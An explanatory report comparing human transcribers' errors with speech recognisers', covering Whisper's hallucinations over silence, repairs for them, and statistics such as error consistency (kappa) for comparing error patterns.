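Microsoft's transcribers omitted these common words more often than its recogniser did, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them less often than IBM's recogniser. Both companies used the same recordings, so the type of speech cannot explain the difference. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers, who worked in the ordinary way, left out their ten most-omitted words more than three times as often as IBM's best transcriber, who was hand-picked and had more time, written guidelines and the whole conversation to listen to. The lists cover only common words, and the two companies scored their transcripts separately, but differences in scoring alone are unlikely to explain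 such a large gap.

A simple summary of the differences would be that people omit and mishear words while machines insert them. Only part of this holds up:

- People did omit more than the recogniser in Microsoft's comparison, especially on CallHome. They omitted less in IBM's broadcast-news study, and apparently less on the telephone calls as well when they worked carefully.
- People misheard words less often than the recogniser in all four sets of recordings for which full figures exist. Their substitution rate was between about half and four-fifths of the machine's.
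- Insertions were rare for both. The recognisers clearly made more of them only on CallHome, mostly by splitting one misheard word into several.

The most consistent difference is therefore that these recognisers wrote wrong words more often than people did. A tendency to omit words seems specific to one transcription method, so it should not count as a general human trait.

### Why do people leave words out?

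Xiong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the omissions by Microsoft's vendor: transcribers may avoid writing down something they are unsure of, and they have to work quickly. Mansfield and colleagues similarly suggest that people may save their energy and write nothing when the audio is unclear.

Developers, by contrast, adjust a recogniser to achieve the lowest possible word error rate. Recognisers like Microsoft's give each candidate transcript several scores, such as how well it fits the sound and how likely its word sequence is. The developers choose how to weight these scores by testing different weights on practice recordings. Mansfield and colleagues think this process explains why the recogniser's insertions and omissions were more evenly balanced than people's.

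The scoring formula makes it clear why guessing pays. Let r be the probability that the speaker said a word at a certain point, and q the probability that the best guess is right if they did. Leaving a gap leads to an omission whenever there was a word, so the expected number of errors is r. Writing the guess leads to no error only if there was a word and the guess is right, so the expected number of errors is 1 − rq. The guess is therefore better when

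1 − rq < r, or equivalently r > 1 / (1 + q)

If a guess has an even chance of being right (q = 0.5), writing it improves the expected score whenever the probability that there was a word is above two-thirds. If there was certainly a word (r = 1), even a very poor guess cannot make the score worse, because a substitution counts the same as an omission. A transcriber thinking of the reader might still prefer to leave a gap, since a wrong word can mislead. Microsoft's transcribers had no special instructions on whether to guess.

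Harrington and colleagues observed this difference directly with a newer recogniser. They found 69 passages in their recordings that they could not reliably make out, even after repeated listening. The recogniser wrote something for 57 of them (83%) and skipped the other 12 without any sign that something was missing. The researchers left these passages out of their error counts, so the counts do not include what the recogniser wrote where a careful person would have given up.

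People may also fail to notice some words. Zayats and colleagues found that transcribers were particularly likely to miss conversational words and words in disfluencies, where speakers repeat or correct themselves. If a speaker says "I I I" and a transcriber writes "I I", for example, the transcriber has noticed the stumble but not its exact form. Words in disfluencies made up about 12.1% of the careful transcripts and 10.8% of the earlier ones. In a sample of 453 hand-labelled sentences, the earlier transcripts and their labels had captured only 72% of the points at which a speaker broke off. Listeners may use such interruptions to follow a speaker without being aware of them.

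Experience seems to help transcribers notice fillers. Zayats and colleagues mention an earlier finding that transcribers who had done only a few conversations made substantially more errors on "uh" and "um" than those who had done many. But unnoticed fillers explain only a small part of the omissions in Microsoft's comparison. The scoring rules did not penalise people for leaving out hesitations, and missing acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" made up 41 of roughly 1,400 human omissions on CallHome. The recogniser also omitted 61% fewer content words than people did on CallHome, according to Mansfield.

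Another possibility is that the words were hard to hear. Mansfield tested this in the dissertation using about 32,000 errors, which are places where the earlier Switchboard transcripts differ from the corrected ones. Mansfield selected clips that the original transcribers had got wrong and matched them with similar clips that they had got right. Listeners recruited online heard each clip once and chose between a correct and an incorrect written version. For the clips that the transcribers had got right, Mansfield made up the incorrect version. Ten people judged each of the roughly 220 clips.

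The listeners chose correctly 85% of the time for the clips that the transcribers had got right, but only 53% of the time for the others, which is barely better than chance. They did not have to type or keep up with a workload, so haste and typing mistakes cannot fully explain the original errors. The listeners often disagreed with one another rather than consistently sharing the transcribers' mishearings, which suggests that the recordings were ambiguous. They were also more likely to choose a version if it was more predictable, whether or not it was correct.

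A third of the clips tested omissions, and the kind of error made no significant difference to how well the listeners did. This is some evidence against the idea that transcribers hear most of the words they leave out but don't bother to write them, because listeners who saw the missing word on the screen should then have recognised it easily. But the listeners were also limited by hearing each clip only once. IBM's transcribers listened three or four times, and their best transcript had few omissions, which suggests that people can recover many of these words with more effort or context.

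The explanations are compatible. Unclear speech leaves a transcriber unsure of some words, and the time and context available determine how many of them the transcriber can work out. Habits and instructions then affect whether the transcriber guesses the remaining words or leaves them out. No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so we don't know how many omissions each one causes.

The words that people leave out also tend to be predictable. Mansfield found that, on average, the corrected wording was less surprising than the version with words missing, particularly when the missing words were function words. Readers can often do without such words, but a computer system taking part in a conversation may need them. Mansfield and colleagues note that listeners use words like "uh" and "uh-huh" to take turns and to make sense of corrections, even if they would not write them down.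 They conclude that a machine may have to transcribe speech better than people do to converse as well as they do.

### Newer recognisers

The recognisers in these comparisons have an older design. Microsoft's 2016 system had separate models for sounds and word sequences, linked by a pronunciation dictionary, and a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. Such a system cannot write a word outside its vocabulary, which probably contributed to its trouble with rare words. Most newer recognisers use a single network that converts sound directly into text, and their errors may differ. Some produce hallucinations, for example, which hardly feature in the studies above.

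There is much less evidence about how these newer systems' errors compare with those of professionals. Harrington and colleagues discuss the use of recognisers by the police and in healthcare, but they did not have professionals transcribe the same recordings. Legal and medical transcribers know the vocabulary of their field and often work under strict rules. Microsoft's and IBM's comparisons used telephone calls and broadcast news, so they cannot show whether these transcribers would make errors similar to those of Microsoft's vendor.

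The mix of errors a recogniser makes also varies with the speakers. Harrington and colleagues describe an earlier study by Harrington (2023), in which most errors on standard southern British English were omissions, but most on West Yorkshire English were substitutions. A comparison of people with machines could therefore give quite different impressions of how machines fail, depending on which accent it used.

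The kinds of errors also depend on the task. In the dictation tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Google's Gemini had 2.1% wrong words, 1.1% missing words and 3.7% extra words on English recorded in a quiet room. In other languages it had 7.8% wrong words, 2.0% missing words and only 0.9% extra words. Extra words were the largest category for nine of the thirteen entries in the English comparison, but this may overstate how often newer recognisers insert words, because the transcripts were compared with the script. If a speaker stumbled or added a word while reading, a recogniser that transcribed the speech exactly would be marked as making an insertion. A version called Gemini Smart had only 0.7% extra words on the same English test, with almost the same rates of wrong and missing words.

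## When do speech models write words that nobody said?

Microsoft's 2016 recogniser seldom inserted words, but OpenAI's Whisper recognisers, first released in 2022, can write a whole sentence when nobody is speaking. The difference comes from how the two kinds of system produce text.

### How text can continue without speech

In a recogniser of the older design, the weighted scores for each candidate transcript add up roughly as follows:

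score = log p(audio | words) + a × log p(words) + b × (number of words)

The first term comes from the sound model and the second from a separate language model, and developers choose the weights a and b. The sound model has to account for every fraction of a second as either speech or silence, so the first term is very low for a sentence placed over a silent stretch, even if the wording is ordinary. Such a system may mistake a cough for a short word, but it is unlikely to write a long sentence during silence.

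Whisper has no separate language model. One part of its network, the encoder, converts up to 30 seconds of audio into a set of numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a transcript is

p(t₁ | audio) × p(t₂ | audio, t₁) × … × p(end | audio, all tokens so far)

In the simplest setting, the program repeatedly adds the most probable next token to the text until that token is an end-of-text marker. Each token depends on the audio and the text so far, but no rule ties it to a particular stretch of sound.

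Suppose the audio contains only the hum of a fan. The decoder might give "Thank" a probability of 0.35 and the end marker 0.30, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program then writes "Thank", although the margin is narrow and the audio provides almost no evidence for the word. In almost any English text, "you" is very likely to follow "Thank", so the decoder might give it 0.95. The end marker then gets 0.60, and the program stops with the fluent phrase "Thank you" as its transcript.

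Whisper also estimates the probability that the audio contains no speech. By default, a filter discards the text if this estimate is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the tokens is below −1. In the example, the average is (ln 0.35 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.60) / 3, or about −0.54, so "Thank you" would stay in the transcript even if the no-speech estimate were 0.9. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) points out that real hallucinations often pass the filter because the model gives them high probabilities. The paper traces the problem to the training data, 680,000 hours of audio from the Internet that nobody checked by hand. Some stretches of silence or music probably came with unrelated text, so the model learned to write text even when nobody was speaking.

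*Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple linear classifier can separate speech from other sounds using the decoder's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), although the decoder writes confident text for both. The network therefore contains information about whether anyone is speaking, but this does not reliably prevent it from writing words that nobody said.

Other designs also depend on a link between text and audio that can fail. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied two recognisers that do not use Whisper's type of decoder. Skipping the last block of the encoder changed the transcript of nearly every utterance, while skipping a middle block had little effect. The researchers damaged the link on purpose, so the result shows where the link could break but not how often it does.

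### The 2023 tests of Whisper

The best-known figures on hallucination come from a test of an early version of OpenAI's Whisper. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them all through the Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

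The researchers had noticed that invented text tended to change between two runs on the same audio, while correctly transcribed speech stayed the same. For example, one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter", but one went on to describe a large mixing bowl and the other an egg wash. A program therefore picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more tokens than the reference transcript. People then reviewed these and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4% of all segments.

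Over two runs, the 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, so 62 segments had it in only one run. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Some contained descriptions of violence, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some contained thanks to viewers or links to websites.

Hallucinations affected 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses contributed, because speakers with aphasia were silent 41% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the controls. Within each group, however, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the controls). Pauses probably explain some of the difference between the groups, but they don't reliably predict which segments will contain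 hallucinations.

The method almost certainly undercounts hallucinations. As Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge, it missed segments where Whisper produced the same invented words in both runs. This matters because many hallucinations are stock phrases, which can recur. The method also missed cases in which a short invented phrase replaced a longer stretch of speech, because the transcript then had fewer tokens than the reference. The researchers excluded text in other languages too, because they could not easily check whether it was hallucinated.

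"Careless Whisper" reports no comparable hallucinations in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concludes that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison covered only the 187 segments on which Whisper had already failed. A service that invented text on a random 0.5% of segments would have a 39% chance (0.995 to the power of 187) of inventing nothing on those 187, so the comparison cannot show how often the other services failed elsewhere. It does suggest that Whisper's failures were not simply caused by audio that was impossible to transcribe, since the other services handled the same segments without inventing anything.

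In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments. Some hallucinations would have disappeared by chance, since invented text varies between runs. But in the spring, Whisper had hallucinated on an average of 156 of these segments per run, so the improvement was real. The rate of new failures is less clear. In a random sample of 250 of the original segments, Koenecke and colleagues found one hallucination that had not appeared in the spring, which is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 2%.

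### Audio with no speech at all

Later researchers made invented words easy to detect by using audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of noises, animal sounds, machinery and silence, and the model wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, while some outputs credited subtitle makers. Whisper had evidently learned such phrases from online videos.

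How often Whisper wrote text depended heavily on the length of the clip. The Kraków team cut or extended 200 of the files to fixed lengths, and Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths. The team also added other sounds before or after the speech in 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed perfectly. The share of transcripts containing a known stock phrase or a repeating loop was 0.3% with one second of added sound and 44.5% with thirty seconds. Whisper can therefore invent text even when a recording contains speech, if a long stretch without speech comes before or after it.

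*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compared three versions of Whisper in September 2026 by the percentage of clips for which each version wrote at least one word.

| Audio without speech | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room noise (42 clips) | 85.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8 | 89.9 | 80.7 |

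The later versions did somewhat better, but all three still wrote words for most clips. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate is 100% in every cell. The last row is more reliable because the music may include some singing.

Published rates for the same model also vary with the filter. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports a rate of 76% for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of street noises, while Aparin and colleagues report 96%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded text whenever the no-speech estimate was above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues used Whisper's default rule, which discards text only if its average probability is also low, and so lets more text through.

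None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary recordings. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for long loops and for words written where a separate speech detector found no speech. Large-v3 failed in one of these ways on 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut sound from YouTube. The rate was 0.41% on GigaSpeech, which has podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the parts with speech, and 0.01% on a collection of carefully selected readings. Trimming the silence from a test can make the problem nearly disappear. Koenecke and colleagues also used segments cut around sentences, so their 1.4% is a poor guide to the rate on uncut recordings with long gaps.

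### Repairs and their side effects

Two of the 2026 repairs change Whisper's activations while it runs and leave its trained weights alone. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala worked on the decoder. They collected activations from clips without speech for which Whisper had invented text, and from similar clips for which it had correctly written nothing. Subtracting one set from the other showed the main directions in which the two differed. If B contains these directions as rows of length one at right angles to each other, the repair replaces an activation h with

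h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

With α = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along those directions. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and the only direction in B is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). After this change, Whisper's no-speech estimate rises for clips without speech, so the filter discards more of the invented text. The rate of invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44%, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections. Applying the change only when the original no-speech estimate passes a low threshold gave a rate of 3.74%.

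Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands, to find the features that best predicted hallucinations. Shifting 10 of these features in Whisper large-v3 cut its hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, and shifting 25 in Whisper small cut its rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. This suggests that the hallucinations begin before the decoder writes anything.

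Zolkepli retrained Whisper large-v3 on clips without speech, paired with empty transcripts, and on synthetic voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The model could then learn not to write "thank you for watching" over music while still writing it when somebody says it.

The table compares the results for large-v3. The word error rates are for clear readings from audiobooks, and all figures are percentages.

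| Repair | Invented text, before | After | WER, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder features (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Decoder, always on (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 47.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| Decoder, gentler version (same) | 47.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Separate speech detector (same) | 47.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Retraining, on quiet room noise (Zolkepli) | 61.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

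The rows use different sounds and filters, so their starting rates are not comparable. Both repairs had side effects. When the decoder repair was always on, the filter discarded 10.5% of the audiobook clips as containing no speech, so the repair had replaced insertions with omissions. The encoder repair did much more damage in Chinese, where the character error rate on one test rose from 9% to 60%, partly because the autoencoder distorted Chinese speech even before anyone shifted its features.

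Zolkepli found the same trade-off in a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had trained it with clips without speech. This model wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-musical sounds, but it also recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68% for the Whisper model it was based on. It wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word. Zolkepli's retrained model did better, recovering 83% of the spoken phrases, up from 70%. But it still wrote words for 48% of a set of real recordings without speech on which the original model had failed almost every time, and its accuracy fell in other languages.

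A speech detector that removes silence before Whisper receives the audio works less well when the speech is quiet, though it looks like the best option in the table because both rates fall. When Mansoor and colleagues used Silero, a widely used detector, to remove whatever it classed as silence, the word error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, with 44.6% of the words missing. Another detector, TEN, barely changed the error rate (10.7%), but with it Whisper still wrote text for two of ten clips without speech.

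### Counts of all errors

Two studies from November 2026 counted every kind of error in recordings of people talking. In the one by Harrington and colleagues, insertions made up about 4% of the errors, far fewer than substitutions or omissions. They used CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper modified to reduce hallucinations.

A recogniser can hallucinate often over silence even when insertions are such a small share of its errors. Suppose 50 minutes of audio is split into 100 windows of 30 seconds, with 75 words in each window that contains speech. The recogniser gets 10% of the spoken words wrong, makes no insertions during speech, and writes "thank you for watching" in every silent window. If 5 windows are silent, it makes about 710 errors on the speech and 20 insertions, so insertions are under 3% of all errors. If 50 windows are silent, the same recogniser makes 375 errors on the speech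 and 200 insertions, so insertions are 35% of all errors.

The recordings in Harrington and colleagues' study had little silence of this kind. The researchers prepared five-minute extracts of single speakers in a quiet room and found only one error that resembled a hallucination, a fifteen-word utterance that the recogniser wrote twice. The recogniser's largest omission was much longer, eleven seconds of speech with about 50 words.

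Their counting rules also lowered the number of insertions by counting a mishearing like "some of us" for "summer's" as a single substitution and excluding the unintelligible passages. Nobody can tell how much of the recogniser's text for those passages was invented, because nobody knows what the speakers said.

Mansoor and colleagues counted errors by comparing transcripts with the script, but the reader often departed from it. Across all 106 English messages, the reader added 242 words, left out 88 and changed 123. A system that correctly transcribed an added word was therefore marked wrong, which may be why the results seem at first to show the opposite. On English read in a quiet room, extra words were the most common error for nine of the thirteen entries (eleven dictation systems, two of them entered again with a setting that removes hesitations and repetitions).

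Mansoor and colleagues therefore made a second reference from what the reader had actually said. Against this reference, extra words were the largest category for only four entries. The share of extra words fell from 3.7% to 1.6% for Google's Gemini, so the reader had spoken more than half of the words that Gemini seemed to have inserted. For ElevenLabs's system, the share fell only from 8.1% to 5.7%, and the researchers concluded that most of its extra words were never said.

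That conclusion may be too strong, because the second reference still leaves out fillers such as "um", which ElevenLabs transcribes by default. Some of its remaining extra words could be fillers that the reader said. When Mansoor and colleagues rescored the transcripts with rules that remove fillers and standardise numbers, the error rate for ElevenLabs against the script fell by 3.5 points, one of the largest drops of any system. Number formats can also create false insertions. If a system writes "twenty five" where the reference has "25", ordinary scoring counts a substitution and an insertion, although the system recognised the number correctly.

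Extra words were not the largest category in the other recordings either. The same person read 17 other English messages with a fan running, and wrong words were the largest category for all thirteen entries, even when scored against the script. In the ten other language and dialect sets that the researchers pooled, the systems had 7.6% to 13.1% wrong words, 1.9% to 5.7% missing words and 0.5% to 1.2% extra words. Extra words therefore led only in a single set of 73 messages read by one person, and scoring against the script accounts for much of that lead.

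### Tidying up speech

Some of the words that speech models add make a transcript more grammatical. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, 79% of the insertions were short grammatical words. One speaker said "for long time" and the recogniser wrote "for a long time". Another broke off after "I don't know" and began again with "pop culture is", and the recogniser wrote "I don't know what pop culture is". These insertions are closer to an editor's corrections than to "thank you for watching", but they can change the meaning, since the second speaker hadn't said what they didn't know.

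*Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) examined a related behaviour using 5,300 slips of the tongue from podcasts, each labelled with what the speaker said and what they meant to say. In one, a speaker said "username" but meant "password". The researchers transcribed the podcasts with WhisperX, which combines Whisper with a speech detector, and used a program to sort the results.

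| | Intended word (%) | Word as spoken (%) | Something else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in a sound | 81 | 2 | 17 |
| Slips in a whole word | 43 | 31 | 26 |

When a speaker mispronounced a word, the recogniser nearly always either wrote the intended word or made a mistake of its own. This is unsurprising, because the intended word is usually the real word closest to the sound. The figure for whole-word slips is more striking, because words like "username" and "password" sound nothing alike. However, many speakers corrected themselves, so the recording often contained the intended word too, and the recogniser may only have dropped the false start. These corrections raised the share of whole-word slips transcribed as the intended word by about 11 points. The sorting program was also right only about 85% of the time.

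In a strictly verbatim comparison, replacing a slip counts as a substitution and dropping a false start counts as an omission. Tidying up therefore contributes to all three kinds of error, and most of it may not be counted as insertions. Professionals miss repetitions and fillers, which shows that people also tidy up when they transcribe. Alderete and colleagues did not test whether people tidy up less often than WhisperX does.

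Developers can adjust this behaviour. With Gemini's clean-up setting on, its error rate on quiet English fell from 6.9% to 3.9% measured against the script, but rose from 3.7% to 4.6% measured against what the reader said. The rise is within the range of chance, though a setting that deliberately removes spoken words would be expected to cause one.

### Where "models insert" is true

Whisper writes words that nobody said when a recording has long stretches without speech and nothing removes those stretches or filters the text. This is still true in late 2026, but Whisper models behave very differently depending on how a company runs them. Mansoor and colleagues played ten clips of silence and background noise to several versions in October and November. OpenAI's service for complete recordings wrote text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." The researchers' own copy of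 Whisper large-v3 wrote a full stop or "so" for six, and OpenAI's live Whisper service wrote nothing for any of them.

Minor settings can also affect how often Whisper hallucinates. For example, it can track several candidate transcripts instead of always choosing the most probable next token. This is a common way to improve accuracy, but when the Kraków team raised the number of candidates from one to five, the share of speech clips with detected hallucinations rose from 19.5% to 28.2%.

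Other recognisers besides Whisper have this problem, contrary to what the 2023 comparison suggested. Some newer ones attach an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model, and *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes several ways their text can fail to match the audio. They may repeat phrases, translate speech they should transcribe, or carry out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. They may also leave out large parts of the speech, so the same weakness can produce both extra and missing words.

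When speech is continuous and audible, models usually mistake one word for another more often than they add words nobody said. Wrong words were the largest category of error in Harrington and colleagues' study and in most of the dictation tests. The main exceptions are systems that transcribe every repetition and filler but are scored against a text that leaves them out.

Some models mostly leave words out when speech is very quiet. On whispered English, four of the eleven dictation systems left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the others left out at most 3%. One of these four, Qwen, missed words largely because of the speech detector that Mansoor and colleagues had placed in front of the model. Relaxing the detector's settings reduced the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%, and the system still wrote nothing for the ten clips without speech.

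## How can two sets of errors be compared in numbers?

Counting errors by kind is the simplest comparison, and most of the transcription results so far use it. An evaluator can report each kind as a rate (errors per 100 words of the reference transcript) or as a share of all errors, and the share can change while the rate stays the same. In the figures from Xiong and colleagues, the professionals inserted 0.7 words per 100 on both Switchboard and CallHome, but insertions made up 12% of their errors on Switchboard and only 6% on CallHome. The share was smaller on CallHome because they omitted and misheard many more words there. A comparison of error composition should therefore include both rates and shares.

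The counts also depend on how the scoring program lines up the words. Ruiz and Federico (2019), in *Phonetically-Oriented Word Error Alignment for Speech Recognition Error Analysis in Speech Translation*, propose a second pass for places where several errors occur in a row. Their program converts the words in both transcripts into speech sounds, lines up the sounds, and uses the result to correct the error labels.

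To find out whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, evaluators usually compare the two transcripts utterance by utterance, because a mumbled utterance is hard for both sides. The standard tests treat these paired differences in different ways. Suppose that the machine makes one error fewer than the person in eight utterances and five more in another two:

- A sign test only counts who did better in each utterance, so the machine leads by eight to two.
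- In the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the small differences get a rank of 4.5 each and the large ones 9.5, so the machine leads by 36 to 19.
- A matched-pairs test compares the average number of errors. Here the person is ahead, because the machine made two more errors in total.

A pattern like this could explain why only the sign test favoured the recogniser when Mansfield and colleagues compared total errors.

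None of these tests shows whether the human and AI errors fall on the same words. An evaluator has to look at individual items to find that out.

### Errors on the same items

Error consistency measures how far two parties are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it to compare people with image classifiers, adapting it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. The evaluator gives both parties the same items and records only whether each response is right.

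The observed agreement is the share of items that both got right or both got wrong. Some of it would arise even if the errors had nothing to do with each other. If the parties have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors fall independently, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most there could be:

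kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 when the two parties fail on exactly the same items and 0 when their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. Here are three invented results on a test of 1,000 items.

| | Both wrong | One wrong | Both right | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 errors each, 50 shared | 50 | 100 | 850 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
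| 100 errors each, 10 shared | 10 | 180 | 810 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Model with 10 errors, person with 100, 10 shared | 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.892 | 0.17 |

The top two rows have the same error rates and differ only in overlap. Ten shared errors would be expected by chance, because a party that fails on 10% of all items should also fail on about 10% of the 100 items the other got wrong. Observed agreement alone would be misleading, since it is 82% even for these unrelated errors.

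A shorter formula gives the same results. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and s is the share of items that both got wrong,

kappa = 2(s − e₁e₂) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂)

For the top row, this is 2(0.05 − 0.01) / 0.18, or 0.44. Statisticians call the term in brackets a covariance. As *More Accurate, Less Human* points out, kappa therefore measures whether two parties find the same items difficult.

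Two systems can have a positive kappa and still work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same output. Shared errors can also have trivial causes. If every participant sees the images in the same order and gets tired towards the end, they will all make more errors on the same late images, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each person.

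### Why unequal accuracy lowers kappa

In the bottom row of the table, the person also made an error on every item that the model got wrong. The overlap is as large as the two error counts allow, but kappa is only 0.17 because the person made 90 more errors than the model.

The highest possible kappa follows from the short formula. If e₁ is the smaller error rate, the two parties can share at most all of the errors it represents, so s = e₁ and

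highest kappa = 2e₁(1 − e₂) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂)

For a person who makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the highest possible kappa is 1 if the model also makes 100 errors, 0.64 if it makes 50, 0.31 if it makes 20, and 0.02 if it makes one. If the model makes no errors and the person makes at least one, kappa is 0. If neither makes any errors, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

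Kappa also has a lower limit. If two parties make 100 errors each and share none, kappa is −0.11, so on an easy test even errors that never overlap look close to unrelated.

Geirhos and colleagues interpret a kappa of zero as a sign that two parties use different strategies, but this inference fails when accuracy is nearly perfect. A model that makes no errors might solve a task the same way people do, apart from their occasional slips, and kappa would still be zero.

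Reporting both accuracies and the highest possible kappa next to the measured one is safer than trying to correct kappa by rescaling it between its lowest and highest possible values. Rescaling would give the model with 10 errors a score of 1, but it would also give 1 to a model with a single error if the person happened to get that item wrong.

### Kappa as a share of copied responses

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to interpret kappa. If a model copied a person's result, right or wrong, on a randomly chosen share of the items and answered the rest independently, kappa would equal the share copied, provided the two had the same accuracy.

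If a person and a model each make 100 errors and kappa is 0.44, the model would copy about 44 of the person's errors. It would answer the other 56 items the person got wrong independently and get about 10% of them wrong, or roughly 6, for a total of about 50 shared errors.

If the accuracies differ, the share has to be multiplied by a factor:

kappa = share copied × 2p(1 − p) / (p + q − 2pq)

Here p is the accuracy of the party being copied and q is the accuracy of the copier. For the model with 10 errors, the formula implies that the model copies 10% of the person's results and gets everything else right. But the same data also fit a person who copies 91% of the model's results and gets everything else wrong. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, so copying is a way to interpret kappa and doesn't explain how the errors came about.

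If people are right on exactly half of the items, the factor is 1 whatever the model's accuracy, and kappa equals the share of human results that the model copied. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend choosing such items when comparing several models with people. At the end of the paper, however, they advise aiming for an accuracy of around 75% and staying below 90%. Experimenters often keep tests at a moderate difficulty so that participants stay motivated. If people are right on 75% of the items and a model on 90%, kappa would be 1.25 times the share copied.

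Choosing items that people get right half the time makes kappa easier to interpret, but it does not remove the limit. A model that is right on 99% of such items can have a kappa of at most 0.02, because it could match the human results more often only by making more mistakes. The advice also doesn't suit questions with two possible answers, since people who guess will be right half the time.

### How many items are enough?

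A kappa from a small test can be far from its true value. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which works as follows:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Keep the two parties' results on each item together.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest form a 95% confidence interval.

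If two parties each make 100 errors on 1,000 items and share 50 of them, a standard approximation gives an interval for kappa of about 0.35 to 0.54. With the same proportions on 100 items, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.73, a range from slight to strong overlap. Harder items narrow the interval, because errors provide most of the information. If both parties were right on half of 1,000 items and had the same kappa, the interval would be about 0.39 to 0.50. A test on which they were right 90% of the time would need roughly 2.7 times as many items to be equally precise.

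Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 responses from each party. In their simulations, intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 responses, and 0.2 is roughly the gap between people and machines in a well-known study of image recognition. When they added intervals to that study's ranking of 52 models, no model was clearly separate from its neighbours. Before collecting data, researchers can use the copying model to simulate results and see how many items they will need.

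Bootstrapped estimates of kappa tend to be too low when accuracy is nearly perfect. If a model makes one error in 100 items, about 37% of the resampled sets will leave that error out, and kappa in those sets is 0 or undefined.

To check whether an overlap in errors could be due to chance, Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of decision-makers whose errors were independent. In a test of 160 items, the length of two of the experiments they analysed, such pairs can easily reach a kappa of 0.15 or −0.15.

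To compare two models, the evaluator should also calculate the difference between their kappas in every bootstrap set, since the models have usually responded to the same items. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is too cautious, as *More Accurate, Less Human* notes, and can miss a real difference.

### The same wrong answer

Error consistency treats all shared errors alike, whether or not the two parties gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues proposed misclassification agreement in 2024 to measure whether the wrong answers match. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous.

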